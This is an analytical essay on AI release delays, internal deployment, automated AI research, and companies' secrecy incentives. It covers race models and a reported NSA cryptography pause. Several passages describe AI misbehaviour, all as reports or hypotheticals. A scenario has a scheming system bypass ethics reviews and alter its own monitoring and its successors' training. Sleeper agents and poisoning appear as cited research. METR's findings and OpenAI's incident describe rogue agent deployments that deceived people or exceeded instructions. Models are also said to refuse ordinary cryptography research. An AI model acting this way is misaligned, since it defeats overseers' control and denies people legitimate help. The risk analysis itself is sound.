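The table counts Mythos Preview's hold from its first use by staff. Counted from the public announcement, it lasted nine weeks.

| System | Start | End | Length | Main stated reason | Who had access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version) | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | Nearly 9 months | Misuse | Staff and a few research groups |
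| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 months | Safety testing and improvements | Staff, outside testers and Microsoft |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, with Fable 5 | 15 weeks | Misuse for hacking | Staff, then security partners |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Mid-November 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra | About 7 weeks | Failed alignment tests | No customers |
| Anthropic's next model | November 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment | Nobody, as it is not yet trained |
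| Each new Anthropic frontier model | End of training | Two weeks later | 14 days | Limiting self-improvement | Staff, but not for capabilities research |

Anthropic held Mythos Preview for 15 weeks, close to the 3.6-month pause that is a common result in Bostrom's model. OpenAI held GPT-2 and GPT-4 for longer than that, but no system in the table was held for 1.3 years, the next common length. At the fast rate of progress that Bostrom assumes just after AGI arrives, 15 weeks of work would remove a little under 30% of the risk, and six weeks about 13%. These figures are generous because they assume that developers spend the time making the system itself safer, and Anthropic spent much of the Mythos hold on filters for customers.

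Proposals for a wait before internal use also tend to be longer than 14 days. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a legal minimum that might start at 10 days and rise to 90, during which a company could use a new model only for safety testing. Even at 14 days, that would be stricter than Anthropic's rule, which applies only to capabilities research. The AI Futures Project has discussed allowing only models at least nine months old to assist with AI research. It also wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

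Developers seem to be holding systems back for less time as the systems become more capable, though a handful of cases can't establish a trend. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that delays a release by six weeks forgoes about as much progress as it would have in twelve weeks a year earlier. Researchers can still do only six weeks' worth of study in that time, unless AI speeds up safety research to the same degree.

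These developers mostly withheld systems because they feared what customers would do or, in OpenAI's case, because a model failed particular tests. None withheld a finished system because it did not understand how the system worked. By that standard, they could not have released any of their recent models. A company can address misuse or failed tests by improving its filters or training a model that passes, and then release the model without understanding its design much better than before. Each developer also decided for itself when it had fixed the problem well enough to release.

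Nor did withholding a system from the public usually mean isolating it, since staff and partners went on using it.

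## What happens when a withheld system is put to work inside its own company?

In March 2026, before Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, its staff were already using the model, and it was speeding up their work on later ones. The company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

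Researchers at the leading AI companies often start using new models before release, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop with company staff, academics and officials. Some tools are never released. Google's engineers have a coding assistant trained on the company's private data, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, says its one product will be a safe superintelligence, so if it built an AGI along the way, the public would probably never use it.

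### Why a company gains most by keeping its best system

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, makes the economic argument for keeping a system in-house. An AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour is its researchers' work, so a system that can do that work may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Selling it would also give rivals the same help, which matters a great deal if the first company to reach AGI takes most of the market.

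The possible gain in labour is very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. The leading companies employ thousands. (The paper's many authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.)

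The gain compounds when a company gives its best system research work, such as writing code, running experiments and preparing training data. More of this work gets done each month, so the company finds better training methods sooner and uses them to build a stronger system. The stronger system then replaces the old one in this work, and the next round goes faster. None of this requires a release, and each round gives the company more reason to withhold, because a better automated researcher would be more useful to a competitor.

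This could happen through software alone. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas staff can start using a better model almost at once. Outsiders usually judge a company's progress partly by its chip purchases and new data centres, but Stix and colleagues point out that a loop of this kind might involve neither.

Stix and colleagues thought companies might cut back on releases, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Sales help pay for the computers that research needs, and a company that stopped selling would lose its customers to rivals. The incentive to withhold should grow as systems do more of the research, but so far it has not outweighed the incentive to sell.

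### How much progress a six-month delay hides

Suppose the public gets each system six months after the company's staff do. If research speeds up to three times its normal pace, the staff's lead grows from six months of progress to 18, measured at the old pace, even though the release delay has not changed.

The table extends this example. The third column is based on an estimate, which Stix and colleagues also use, that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year. At that rate, a company needs only a third of the computing power to train a system to the same standard a year later.

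| Speed of research | Progress hidden by a six-month delay, at the old pace | Hidden gain in efficiency | Delay that would hide only six months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| Twice normal | 12 months | 3 times | 3 months |
| Three times normal | 18 months | 5.2 times | 2 months |
| Ten times normal | 5 years | 243 times | 18 days |

The second row matches an example in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, in which AI raises the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to ninefold. This doubles the speed of progress rather than tripling it, because a ninefold gain would take two years at the old rate.

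Outsiders would also learn of the acceleration late. For the first six months after research speeds up, the company would still be releasing systems it built before the change, at the old pace. Meanwhile, the gap would grow from six months to 18. A government that watched only public products would see nothing unusual until the gap had reached its full size.

Recent delays have been shorter than six months, but research may already be faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has about doubled in a year, the 15-week hold on Mythos Preview hid about as much progress as Anthropic would have made in 30 weeks a year earlier.

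The same arithmetic is a problem for a pause meant for study. One of the most common pauses in Bostrom's model lasts 1.3 years. If staff used the withheld system throughout to do capabilities research at three times the normal speed, they would end the pause with a system nearly four years of normal progress ahead of the one they had set out to understand. A pause gives researchers time to catch up only if the company also limits what it does with the system in the meantime. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small limit of this kind.

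### Danger before release

Many safety rules take effect when a company is about to release a model. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this is too late for powerful AI, which can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. The same timing suits cars and toys, where most of the danger is to the customer.

METR gave three reasons why a model can be dangerous before its release. Someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist, even if nobody is using the model. Employees could misuse it. The model could also pursue aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. A test just before release comes too late for any of these. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before many employees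 use it, if not sooner. It compared this with the precautions laboratories must take with dangerous pathogens even when nobody intends to sell them.

METR considers testing before release necessary but insufficient. Its argument doesn't imply that release is harmless. A released model can do everything an internal one can, and people outside the company can also use it.

### Successors that inherit a fault

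A model used to help build its successor can pass on its own faults, a danger that ordinary internal use does not pose.

Models already have many ways to influence the next generation. They write code for training, filter the training data and grade other models' answers. One company employee told the CSET workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which future models train. He could not have written nearly as many himself, and presumably could not check each one closely. When Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, the model later broke out of simulated sandboxes. If a model prone to shortcuts writes the next model's practice tasks, it may leave shortcuts in them, even by accident, and the next model may learn to take them.

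A worse possibility is that a model does it deliberately. Stix and colleagues use the word "scheming" for systems that covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. They imagine a system whose only instruction is to improve AI research. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, and it learns to get more done by quietly working around them. Training rewards the results, which reinforces the behavior. The company is pleased and gives the system more computing power and independence. Eventually the system alters the software that monitors it and the training of its successors to protect its work from interference.

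This scenario is hypothetical, and every step in it is open to question, but experiments have demonstrated some parts of it. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. They also cite 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models that pass every safety test but misbehave when they meet a particular trigger. People planted those faults on purpose, so the experiments show only that a fault could survive testing if a model planted one, not that a model would do so.

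Speed makes either kind of fault harder to catch. A company has a reason to replace its automated researcher as soon as it has a better one, which leaves little time to examine each model before that model starts work on the next. By the time outside scientists can study a released system, its successor may already have trained another. Anthropic says that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way until people lose control. It also describes a better outcome, with models aligned well enough to find solutions that human researchers have missed, or to stop if they cannot. Anthropic is least certain about this part of its forecast, and says developers might not be able to tell which outcome was happening.

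### Abilities that only a few people have

A company could keep perfect control of its systems and still be dangerous, because the people in control might abuse them.

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove an important check on power. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many other people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers. Any of them can refuse, warn the intended victims or talk to a journalist. If AI systems can do these people's work, the plotters need far fewer people to agree.

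Forethought describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could replace staff with AI systems personally loyal to the leader. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that a government or army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI abilities that matter in a coup, such as hacking, persuasion and military planning.

Internal deployment is how a few people can come to have sole access to a system. Staff also sometimes work with "helpful-only" models, which have not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Stix and colleagues describe an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of the company's next system, who might begin with legitimate work and gradually start using it for themselves. A hidden loyalty could also last if each model helps build the next. An employee who tampered with one model's training data could create a backdoor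 that persisted from each generation to the next.

Power could shift to a company without any plot to seize it, if a government came to depend on that one company's systems for its most important decisions. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also listed a widening gap between internal and public models as a source of concentrated economic power. It called these risks speculative, but noted that companies have often used such imbalances to do widespread harm.

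A company that withholds a system would still have close rivals, and Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of AI capabilities could preserve checks on power. But faster research weakens this protection for the same reason that it widens the gap with the public. If both companies are working at three times normal speed, a rival four months behind is behind by as much progress as a year of work at normal speed would produce.

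Restricting a dangerous system to a few vetted staff leaves fewer people who could steal or misuse it, but also fewer who could notice a colleague misusing it. A company that focuses only on containment could easily make undetected misuse more likely. Stix and colleagues recognize both effects and propose tiers of access, together with a separate board to oversee internal use.

### How much of the work AI already does

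The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in impressing investors but also reports several reasons to discount its own numbers.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, in May | Counts lines, not their importance |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, in the second quarter | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity |
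| Average speed-up of a small training program | 3 times, in May 2025 | 52 times, in April | Depends on how inefficient the original program was |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months before | 76%, in May | Another copy of Claude judged success |
| How often the model's next step beat the researcher's, where the researcher had taken a detour | 51%, in November 2025 | 64%, in April | Only about 20% where the researcher had chosen well |

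A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times faster, so the models are far better than people at this kind of task. They are much weaker at deciding what to do. In the last row, the only direct test of judgement, the models improve on people's mistakes but usually do worse than people's good decisions, so they cannot yet run a research programme.

In an experiment that came closer to independent research, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

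Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's later estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

For its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, agents were doing significant engineering work at these companies. Where progress was easy to check, they could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

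METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

OpenAI's July incident, which involved about 1,200 agents, fits this fairly well. The agents went unnoticed for days, but an active investigation found them within about a day.

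METR found that agents working on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. For now, a successor accidentally inheriting a tendency to cheat is a more pressing worry than a model plotting across generations, which remains hypothetical. Cheating on difficult work is well documented, and the tendency could easily enter a successor's training.

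### Whether bottlenecks slow the loop

Sceptics accept that AI writes the code but doubt that this speeds up the whole process much. Their reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% stays the same, the whole job goes only 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the whole job would go only five times faster. At Anthropic, for example, engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

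Computing power could be a harder limit, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, labour and chips are good substitutes, so a large increase in AI labour could speed up progress without more chips. In their second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, labour and chips are strong complements, so a million extra researchers with no extra chips would achieve little.

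Training time is another constraint, because a large run can take three months or more, however clever the staff. Companies can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but nobody knows how far that can go.

Research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Economists describe this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is 1.5, one doubling of effort lets the same chips run about 2.8 times as much AI labour. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 70% of the time the previous one took, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

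Ho and Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues use, estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But these estimates rest on little data, and sceptics dispute the assumption that nothing else would get in the way.

The evidence on actual progress is mixed too. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but IFP reports that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Extensive use of AI-written code is therefore compatible with a fairly ordinary rate of progress, at least up to that date.

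More figures of the same kind may not settle the matter, because Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away unwelcome evidence. If AI automates more tasks, sceptics can reply that those were the easy ones, and if a model fails at something simple, people who expect fast progress can call it a software problem that somebody will soon fix.

Three observations would better distinguish the two views. The first is whether results from small experiments still hold in the largest models. If they do, a shortage of chips matters much less. The second is whether algorithmic efficiency improves faster as AI labour grows at a company whose computing power for research stays the same. On the feedback view it would, while on the bottleneck view the company would produce more code and ideas but its models would not improve any sooner. The third is whether people keep finding new kinds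 of work that only they can do, or gradually run out of it.

A company could test this directly by giving similar teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. Outsiders cannot, because companies hold the necessary records, and disclosure rules determine whether they must share them. Toner and colleagues suggest one sign that would be fairly easy to report, which is how far the models staff use are ahead of those on sale.

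Bottlenecks would reduce both dangers but not remove them. Even at the normal speed of research, a company that delays release by six months has sole access to the model for that time, and can start using it to train a successor before anyone outside has examined it.

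## Why does open research become harder to sustain as capability rises?

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's leading models, and Google's competitors built products on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size and training method out of the technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

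A stronger version of this view is that open research becomes impossible past some level of capability, because the consequences of publishing become unacceptable to everyone. At least five motives could produce that result. They take effect at different levels of capability and lead companies to hide different things.

### When each motive takes hold

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold research before they have a safety reason, because a model can attract customers before it is dangerous. Once a model sells, publishing how to train it gives competitors free knowledge that the company spent heavily to acquire. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun waiting up to six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic. The commercial motive grows as AI systems do more of the research, because a company then has a reason to keep the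 system to itself as well as the training method.

Commercial pressure to keep research secret mainly affects companies that are ahead. A company that is behind can gain users, recruits and free improvements by publishing, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025 when it released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had trained them. Commercial pressure alone would therefore not stop everyone from publishing.

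Fear of misuse starts to matter when publication would give many people a harmful ability they lack. This fear led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2 and Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. By September 2026, OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "critical" and planned to limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold weights, tools and particular findings, but hardly a reason to hide that a system exists, because defenders need the warning.

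Once a system is valuable enough, a rival state's spy agency may try to steal it. Guarding against theft requires more thorough secrecy, because the company must protect things it never meant to publish and may have to hide them from most of its own staff.

A company's government may also ask it to keep its work secret once a system can do something the state regards as its own business, which can happen well before AGI. In 2026, a single mathematical skill was enough to prompt such a request. Unlike the commercial motive, government pressure can reach every company in a country at once, including those that would gain by publishing.

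The last motive is the fear of being stopped. If a company reveals a very capable or badly behaved system, officials may restrict it, as happened in June 2026 when a government order made Anthropic withdraw two models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models without announcing it. This fear should be greatest around AGI, when governments have the most reason to step in. It is also the hardest motive to detect, since a company acting on it would not say so, and it gives companies a reason to hide evidence of danger in particular.

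### A race in which the winner's caution sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known theoretical argument against sharing news of progress. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the outcome then depends only on that team's safety level. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

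A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill counts compared with skipping precautions. If μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled rival by dropping its precautions.

Take two teams, neither of which knows how capable either of them is. They choose the same safety level, and each wins half the time. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/2, so both teams choose

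s = μ/(2e)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, they choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. A weak team knows it will probably lose unless it cuts corners on safety, while a strong team has less need to. In equilibrium, each team now chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + e), again up to a limit of 1. The more capable team always wins, so a disaster is likely only when both teams are weak.

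If both teams' capabilities are public, the danger depends on the leader's advantage, Δ, and is greatest when the teams are close together, even if both are very good. The second team can overtake only by accepting more risk than the leader does, so the leader chooses the highest level of safety at which overtaking isn't worth the extra risk to its rival. That level is Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 30%, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

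The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's equations.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, and people often cite it in favour of secrecy. But a company can't bring about complete ignorance by keeping quiet, because it still knows about its own progress. Hiding that progress from rivals only moves the teams from the last column to the one before it, which lowers the risk in two rows, raises it in one and leaves it unchanged in the other.

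Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work, so the teams were in effect ignorant of their own capability. That was reasonable then, but it is much less so for companies that test their models every week and can roughly predict what the next one will do.

The benefit of ignorance also shrinks as more teams join. When there are five teams instead of two, with full enmity and μ = 2, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%.

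The result also depends on other assumptions. The teams learn about one another's capability, but never about one another's precautions or how dangerous the technology is. They choose their safety level once and cannot negotiate, stop or respond to what a rival does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

### What changes when rivals can react

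Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that can react to each other. Each firm advances at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on whichever technology is more advanced, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

A firm continues as long as the next step would raise its profit, in percentage terms, by more than the added chance of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 units of time. Two competing firms may continue longer, but if they can see each other's decisions, they stop by about 3.5. (Both figures come from putting the paper's parameters into its formulas.) Competition makes the outcome more dangerous, but the race still ends because a firm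 that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too.

That reasoning fails when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the rival's progress meanwhile adds to the danger. If the delay is long enough, both firms may reasonably keep racing forever, which makes the disaster certain.

Faster monitoring does not always help firms stop racing. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. At a moderate level of trust, faster monitoring can tempt each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Both firms stopping immediately is then no longer a possible outcome, though it becomes possible again if monitoring is faster still. If trust is low, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

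The two papers are compatible because the 2013 model concerns the danger of knowing who is ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh's concerns the benefit of knowing whether a rival has stopped. A company could therefore keep its methods and the size of its lead secret while letting competitors check that it has paused. Amodei's public announcement of Anthropic's training delay was roughly such a signal, though Fudenberg and Koh model permanent stops and Anthropic's delay was for six weeks.

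### Openness about what?

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. In the longer term, he thinks openness about safety measures and goals is probably good, but openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives. The winner might then have no time for safety methods that cause delay or limit performance.

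The 2013 model shows why publishing code and science is dangerous. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain 30% safety without falling behind. If it publishes a method that helps its rival cut that lead to 0.1, it can maintain only 10%. Publishing a safety technique makes the outcome safer whoever wins, as long as using the technique doesn't slow development much. Openness about goals might reduce enmity, and lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model.

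Whether to be open about capabilities is a harder question, and Bostrom says only "possibly". A competitor can't learn how to build a system from its test score, but may hurry after seeing it. Publishing the score also lets everyone else know what is coming.

Safety research and commercially useful research overlap in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began largely as safety research but also made chatbots much easier to sell. A company that promises to publish all its safety work will sometimes have to choose between keeping that promise and keeping its lead over competitors.

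Bostrom also points out that the answer may depend on whose interests count. If open science speeds up progress, people alive today get the benefits sooner, so a policy made for them could accept more of the risk. The same question was central to the argument over his later paper on timing.

### The physicists' silence, 1939–40

Nuclear fission research is the usual precedent for scientists agreeing to stop publishing. German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a chain reaction might be possible if each fission released more neutrons. In February 1939, before anyone had published evidence that it did, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris and asked for restraint in publishing. Szilard and Enrico Fermi soon detected the neutrons, and asked the American journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

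Joliot's group refused, cabling that the proposal was reasonable but came too late because the American press already had news of similar work. The Americans saw no point in keeping quiet alone and went ahead with their own papers. On 22 April, Joliot's group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission in *Nature*. On 24 April, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

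The second attempt worked better. In 1940, with Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee through the US National Research Council. Journal editors sent it papers on uranium, and it asked authors to delay publication. Nobody was legally bound to comply, but American physicists generally did, and important work on plutonium remained unpublished until 1946.

This silence may have done some good. Fermi found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and judged it unsuitable, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much difference that made. But the silence was also evidence of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists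 had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

The committee succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because of the war and partly because most of the key researchers now worked in a few allied countries and submitted to the same journals. But the most damaging facts were already public, and by 1940 every major power knew that fission released spare neutrons.

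### The dispute over cryptography

Cryptography is the study of codes and how to break them. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking service, did most of this work until academics took it up in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Three researchers at MIT soon produced a working system, RSA.

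In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned the engineers' professional society that papers at its upcoming conference might break arms export law. MIT temporarily stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper. Hellman took legal advice and gave his talk. MIT resumed mailing the RSA paper, which appeared in a journal in early 1978. That year the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors, one of them the academic George Davida, and withdrew both orders after protests.

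The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group that included academics recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in their work, but public cryptography kept growing and now protects most internet traffic.

The NSA did better with a secret known to very few people. In the 1970s, IBM's researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, while designing a national encryption standard. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, and the method stayed secret for about 15 years, until academics found it independently and published it around 1990. British government mathematicians also invented public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman, but said nothing until 1997, two decades after the idea had become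 public.

In both fields, secrecy lasted as long as everyone who knew the secret cooperated and nobody else worked it out. AI companies are less able to keep secrets than wartime physicists were. Their staff move between competitors, several companies work on the same problems with similar methods, and capable developers in China have no reason to join an American agreement. Better AI could also shorten the time before someone else makes the same discovery.

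### What AI companies have stopped publishing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, scores developers' openness out of 100. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Stricter questions and a different group of companies explain some of the fall. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Both companies had been known for publishing their models' weights. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using their models.

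The index measures information about products, so it is weak evidence of whether companies are publishing less science. Companies also publish more about safety than they used to. Anthropic and OpenAI issue long reports on how their models behave in tests, and such reports hardly existed before GPT-4. OpenAI predicted this combination in its 2018 charter. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its ordinary publishing and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

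Anthropic's work on cryptography shows what one company is now willing to publish. In July 2026 it openly published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One greatly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November it published further results on the lattice mathematics behind some of the newest encryption standards, and these did not threaten deployed systems either.

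In the same months, its researchers found weaknesses in encryption that people do rely on, and Anthropic did not publish those.

### The NSA's request

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were not affected. They did not name any algorithm, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

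By then, newspapers had reported that the NSA had asked the companies to pause their research on breaking codes and to confine any further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. They said Google's work stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei also says it is unclear whether every company complied.

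The companies' statement does not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The pauses are well reported but not officially confirmed, and their extent is uncertain. Anthropic's publication of 30 November suggests that its pause, if there was one, started after that work or did not cover it.

The Jerusalem Post story reports that the NSA has shown the companies proposals for more rules. People in the industry would need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency would see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field, though he called encryption a bit of a special case.

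Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of this. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and calls it essential to disclose dangerous discoveries responsibly. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself. People trust a code because attempts to break it have failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. The joint statement quotes her approvingly on this point, which is awkward if both companies had already paused. The article states that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

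Her distinction seems right for weaknesses that defenders can repair. Delaying publication gives them time to replace the weak encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. Halting the research gives defenders no extra time if someone else is making the same discoveries. The best argument for a halt is that it leaves no new findings to steal. The strength of that argument depends on how far behind other countries are, which outsiders cannot judge.

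Silence has already caused harm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes security experts trying to work out from hints which codes are affected. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. One expert studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred an attack on a common type of encryption key, much as Flyorov had drawn conclusions from missing papers. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed and expensive replacement of encryption everywhere.

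Academic research may suffer too. In Grubbs (2026), *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan says that AI models now refuse to help some colleagues with ordinary research that they would have helped with weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the NSA could use them to get the control over academic cryptography that it has wanted at various times for half a century. The agency has mixed interests because it protects American codes and also breaks other people's.

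### Whether "impossible" is the right word

Some kinds of openness become nearly impossible to sustain as capability rises. A leading company that published the weights of its strongest model, or a full account of how to train it, would give up its commercial lead, help anyone who wanted to misuse the model, and give foreign governments what their spies would otherwise have to steal. These are three of the five motives for secrecy, and each grows stronger with capability. It is hard to imagine the developer of a first AGI freely publishing how to build it, unless the developer is behind in some other respect or wants to destroy a rival's advantage.

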